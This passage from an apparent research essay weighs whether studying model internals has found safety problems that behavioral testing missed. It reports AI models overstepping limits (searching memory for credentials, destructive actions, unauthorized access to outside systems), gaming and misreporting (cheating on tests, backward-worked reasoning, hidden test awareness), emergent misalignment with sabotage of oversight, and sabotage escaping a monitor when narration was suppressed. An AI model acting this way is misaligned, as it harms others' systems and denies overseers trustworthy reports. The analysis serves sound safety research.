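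Steering toward peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model pause to think less often and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration or paranoia, or toward traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the opposite effect. Without steering, vectors for positive emotions were also more active just before a destructive action than just before the model paused to think in an otherwise similar session.

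Anthropic calls the effect of the emotions somewhat unexpected. It suggests that negative emotions may make the model hesitate, much as they can make people ruminate, and that the extra thought helps it notice the risks.

This finding is the best confirmed of those from Mythos Preview, because the steering experiments agree with the unsteered sessions. It was only partly undirected, since the researchers had chosen the behavior and the emotions beforehand, but the direction of the effect surprised them. Behavioral testing might also have revealed it. A tester could see from the transcripts that the model was less destructive when it stopped to think, and could rewrite users' messages to be calmer or more anxious to see what changed. But many testers would not have thought to try this, and the warning would be useful to a developer who wanted to give an assistant a more relaxed personality.

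The warning may not apply to other kinds of misconduct. When the model repeatedly failed at a task, its representations of desperation grew stronger, then weakened once it had cheated on the test. A monitor that treated calm as the danger sign would therefore track the wrong signal for this kind of cheating.

The same investigation also found, surprisingly, that increasing a latent associated with misconduct can prevent the misconduct, which affects what counts as confirmation. The model had once searched a running program's memory for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have, and a latent for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. Increasing that latent led the model to flag the task as unsafe and refuse. Decreasing it also stopped the search, but because the model never considered searching and went about the task in an ordinary way. In some other settings, moderate steering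 toward such a latent increased misconduct and stronger steering reduced it.

Anthropic thinks these latents represent both the risky action and its wrongness. That could produce the pattern in a toy model that takes a risky step only if it considers the step and then doesn't refuse.

| Steering | Considers the step | Refuses, having considered it | Takes the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly away from the latent | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
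| None | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Moderately toward it | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| Strongly toward it | 95% | 95% | 4.75% |

A researcher who tried only strong steering toward the latent would conclude that it prevents the risky step, while one who tried only moderate steering would conclude that it causes it. Researchers therefore need to try several strengths to confirm what a latent does. They also need to read the replies, because a simple score counts both a refusal and an honest alternative as "no misconduct".

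### The toxic persona

OpenAI's candidate finding began with a strange behavior. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

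The researchers wanted to know why such narrow training had such broad effects. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misalignment, and used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to measure how much fine-tuning had increased each latent's average activity. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the about 1,000 latents that had increased most. Ten had especially strong effects. Steering toward them made the original model misaligned, and steering away from them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

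The strongest of the ten responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others involved sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice. Those characters also do other bad things, which would explain the bank robbery.

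This is a good explanation with strong causal support, but the researchers acknowledge that the misaligned behavior was already known, and they used it to select the latents. The toxic persona latent ranked only tenth by increase in activity, so the ranking alone would not have identified it as the most important.

They also tried the first step without the 44 prompts, measuring activity only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones still appeared among the top 100. An auditor could read 100 labels in an hour or two and would probably notice one about toxic speech. This is promising, though the researchers already knew which latents they hoped to see. The auditor would also have only a suspicion, with no known behavior to test it on.

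The toxic persona latent gave early warning of misalignment. The researchers trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, with 6,000 examples in each mixture. The latent became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. In the mixtures they tried, misalignment first appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

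Nobody showed that the 5% models were misaligned, so we can't conclude that the latent detected a misalignment that behavior didn't show. The models that later showed misalignment had been trained on different mixtures with more bad data. The 5% models might still have been misaligned, because a score of zero doesn't exclude rare failures. If a tester reads ten replies to each of the 44 prompts and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of misaligned replies could still be about 0.7%. But the latent might equally have been responding to bad advice that had not yet changed the models' behavior elsewhere.

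The cause wasn't well hidden either. Of the 6,000 examples, 300 were bad, so someone who checked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad example. They might not recognize subtly wrong health advice, but a capable language model could help them spot it.

A second result is better confirmed by behavior. The toxic persona latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Other behavioral tests also found the problem that the main test had missed, showing that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

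Another model's written reasoning also hinted at the same explanation. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for insecure code, the model sometimes wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy" persona. A researcher who read that could have guessed that fine-tuning strengthens undesirable characters, then tested the guess by prompting. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning this way, so the latents contributed more for that model. Wang and colleagues also say the autoencoder gave them useful hypotheses faster than simpler ways of studying activations.

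During the same project, they found a problem they hadn't known about in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI uses internally and that has no safety training. The model sometimes recommended suicide to users without being prompted to. This behavior accounted for part of its 7% misalignment score, so a behavioral test was enough to show it.

### Older findings and the newest models

In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues steered language models with latents for known and unknown entities and found a possible reason why the models invent facts. But people already knew that models invented facts.

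Anthropic's attribution graphs from 2025 produced an arguably more surprising finding. The researchers hadn't expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to plan its rhymes, and steering confirmed that it sometimes did. Planning a rhyme doesn't make a model unsafe, so the finding matters for safety only indirectly, by showing that a model can prepare for something later in its reply without writing the plan down.

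Another graph from that work showed unfaithful reasoning. Given a hard math problem and a user's suggested answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from the suggestion to find steps that would lead to it. This is relevant to safety because the written steps looked like an independent calculation. A tester could investigate this without examining the model's internals, by changing the suggested answer and checking whether the steps change to match. That test could show how often the problem occurs, while the graph shows how the model arrived at its steps in one case.

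In its newest models, Anthropic seems to use internals more to check for known concerns than to search for new ones. For example, the audit scores for Mythos 5.2 that cheema discusses rate states that researchers had named in advance. A high score is only the judge's interpretation of the readouts, since scoring doesn't require testing whether changing the state changes the model's choices. Researchers were also specifically looking for unspoken awareness of tests, which may be the most consequential thing these methods have measured.

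Behavior has revealed the most serious recent incidents. The UK AI Security Institute noticed from Mythos 5's actions that the model had gone beyond its hacking exercise, and Anthropic investigated afterward. Safety-relevant findings should change risk judgments, and behavioral incidents have done so. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of such incidents.

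None of the candidates meets all three conditions.

| Candidate | Undirected? | Confirmed? | Hidden from a competent search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct in flagged training transcripts | Mostly no | Yes, the actions are in the transcripts | No |
| Guilt while emptying files | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Unspoken reasoning about graders | Possibly | No causal test | The reasoning perhaps, the misconduct no |
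| Positive emotions and destructive actions | Only the direction of the effect | Yes, by steering | Unclear |
| Toxic persona behind emergent misalignment | No | Yes, by steering | The behavior no, the mechanism partly |
| Toxic persona active at 5% bad data | No | Not in those models | Probably not, since the bad data could be found |
| Latents for known and unknown entities | No | Yes, by steering | The behavior no, the mechanism perhaps |
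| Planned rhymes | Partly, within a chosen task | Yes, by steering | Perhaps, but not a safety problem |
| Working backward from a suggested answer | No | Testable by changing the suggestion | No |
| Unspoken awareness of tests | No | Partly, by steering | Often |

### When searching the data worked better

Anthropic also tried to learn how training had made some kinds of misconduct more common. A model first learns to predict text and then goes through post-training, which turns it into an assistant. The researchers collected transcripts containing misconduct, cut them off just before it, and had both the pretrained model and the finished one continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behavior had increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. The comparison is imperfect because the text leading up to misconduct may itself make the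 pretrained model more likely to misbehave.

The researchers had difficulty tracing these changes to particular representations. If post-training had simply strengthened a latent for cheating, its activity should have risen and steering with it should have produced more cheating. But the effects of individual latents often changed during training, so higher activity didn't have a fixed meaning. A latent's effect on behavior also didn't clearly correlate with the change in its activity.

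In some cases, the researchers got an answer from a much simpler method, searching the training data for phrases or commands from the misconduct. They found data that had specifically reinforced very similar behavior. Anthropic concluded that at least some of the changes were easier to understand in terms of such data than general mechanisms inside the model.

This is a reason to doubt that comparing a model's internals before and after training will show what the training did. The method also shows why a competent search has to include the training data, which can reveal a cause that nobody would guess from a conversation. Anthropic's verbalizer helped researchers trace Opus 4.6's odd language switches to faulty training examples, but they were investigating because the switches had already been noticed.

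A text search needs a known behavior with a distinctive phrase, so it can't begin an open-ended investigation, and outside auditors rarely have the training data. It would also have failed on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Searching that advice for bank robberies would presumably have found none. The persona latents could explain the connection because they linked two kinds of text that don't share any obvious words.

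### What the missing case shows

Researchers search behavior far more thoroughly than internals. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and a fourth incident turned up among them.

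Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. The first attempt shows that a text search can miss things even when researchers know what to look for, but they can now search hundreds of millions of transcripts.

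A property that both kinds of search could detect will therefore usually turn up in behavior first. Millions of users also notice odd replies, but few people can inspect a commercial model's activations. Counting who noticed a problem first therefore understates what internals might have revealed with equal effort. But the difference in effort doesn't explain why the candidates that researchers did find inside models either lack confirmation or show signs in the text.

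The missing case is harder to interpret because laboratories choose what to publish. A laboratory that discovered a hidden danger by examining internals could use the finding to promote its research. But publishing it would mean admitting that one of its models contained a hidden danger, so the laboratory might keep quiet or leave out details outsiders would need to judge the claim.

An outside review gives some idea of how much the published evidence can differ from what a company knows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the company trained these models, and its alignment assessment. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined an internal version of the report. Jurkovic,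 Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, the METR reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers criticized the case as a whole and did not assess white-box tools separately. But Anthropic's alignment assessments include white-box analysis, and even with it, the reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment.

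Suppose we start with a 50% chance that some current model has a dangerous property that only a search of internals would reveal. Suppose also that, if there is one, present searches have a 30% chance of finding it, and that a laboratory would publish half of such findings in enough detail to count as a clear case. Even if the property existed, we would then have only a 15% chance of seeing a clear case, so not having seen one lowers the probability from 50% to about 46%. The absence would be much stronger evidence if several laboratories had run large, undirected searches and promised to publish the results.

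This matters more for claims about what internals-first research has already achieved. Its defenders can point to explanations, useful monitoring and several surprises, but they don't yet have a clear example of the discovery that would best justify the approach, which is a safety problem that behavior would not have shown.

In future models, internals may be more likely to show safety problems that a competent search of the text would miss, because the text may reveal less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Digital Applied's summary of the Mythos 5 card reports that, on one software benchmark, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught all of its sabotage, but missed 9.2% of it when a line added to the prompt stopped the model from narrating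 what it was doing.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its main effort away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, alongside basic research. Monitoring could catch problems that aren't visible in the text, but someone usually has to decide what to monitor for, and the search for causes starts with behavior someone has already seen.
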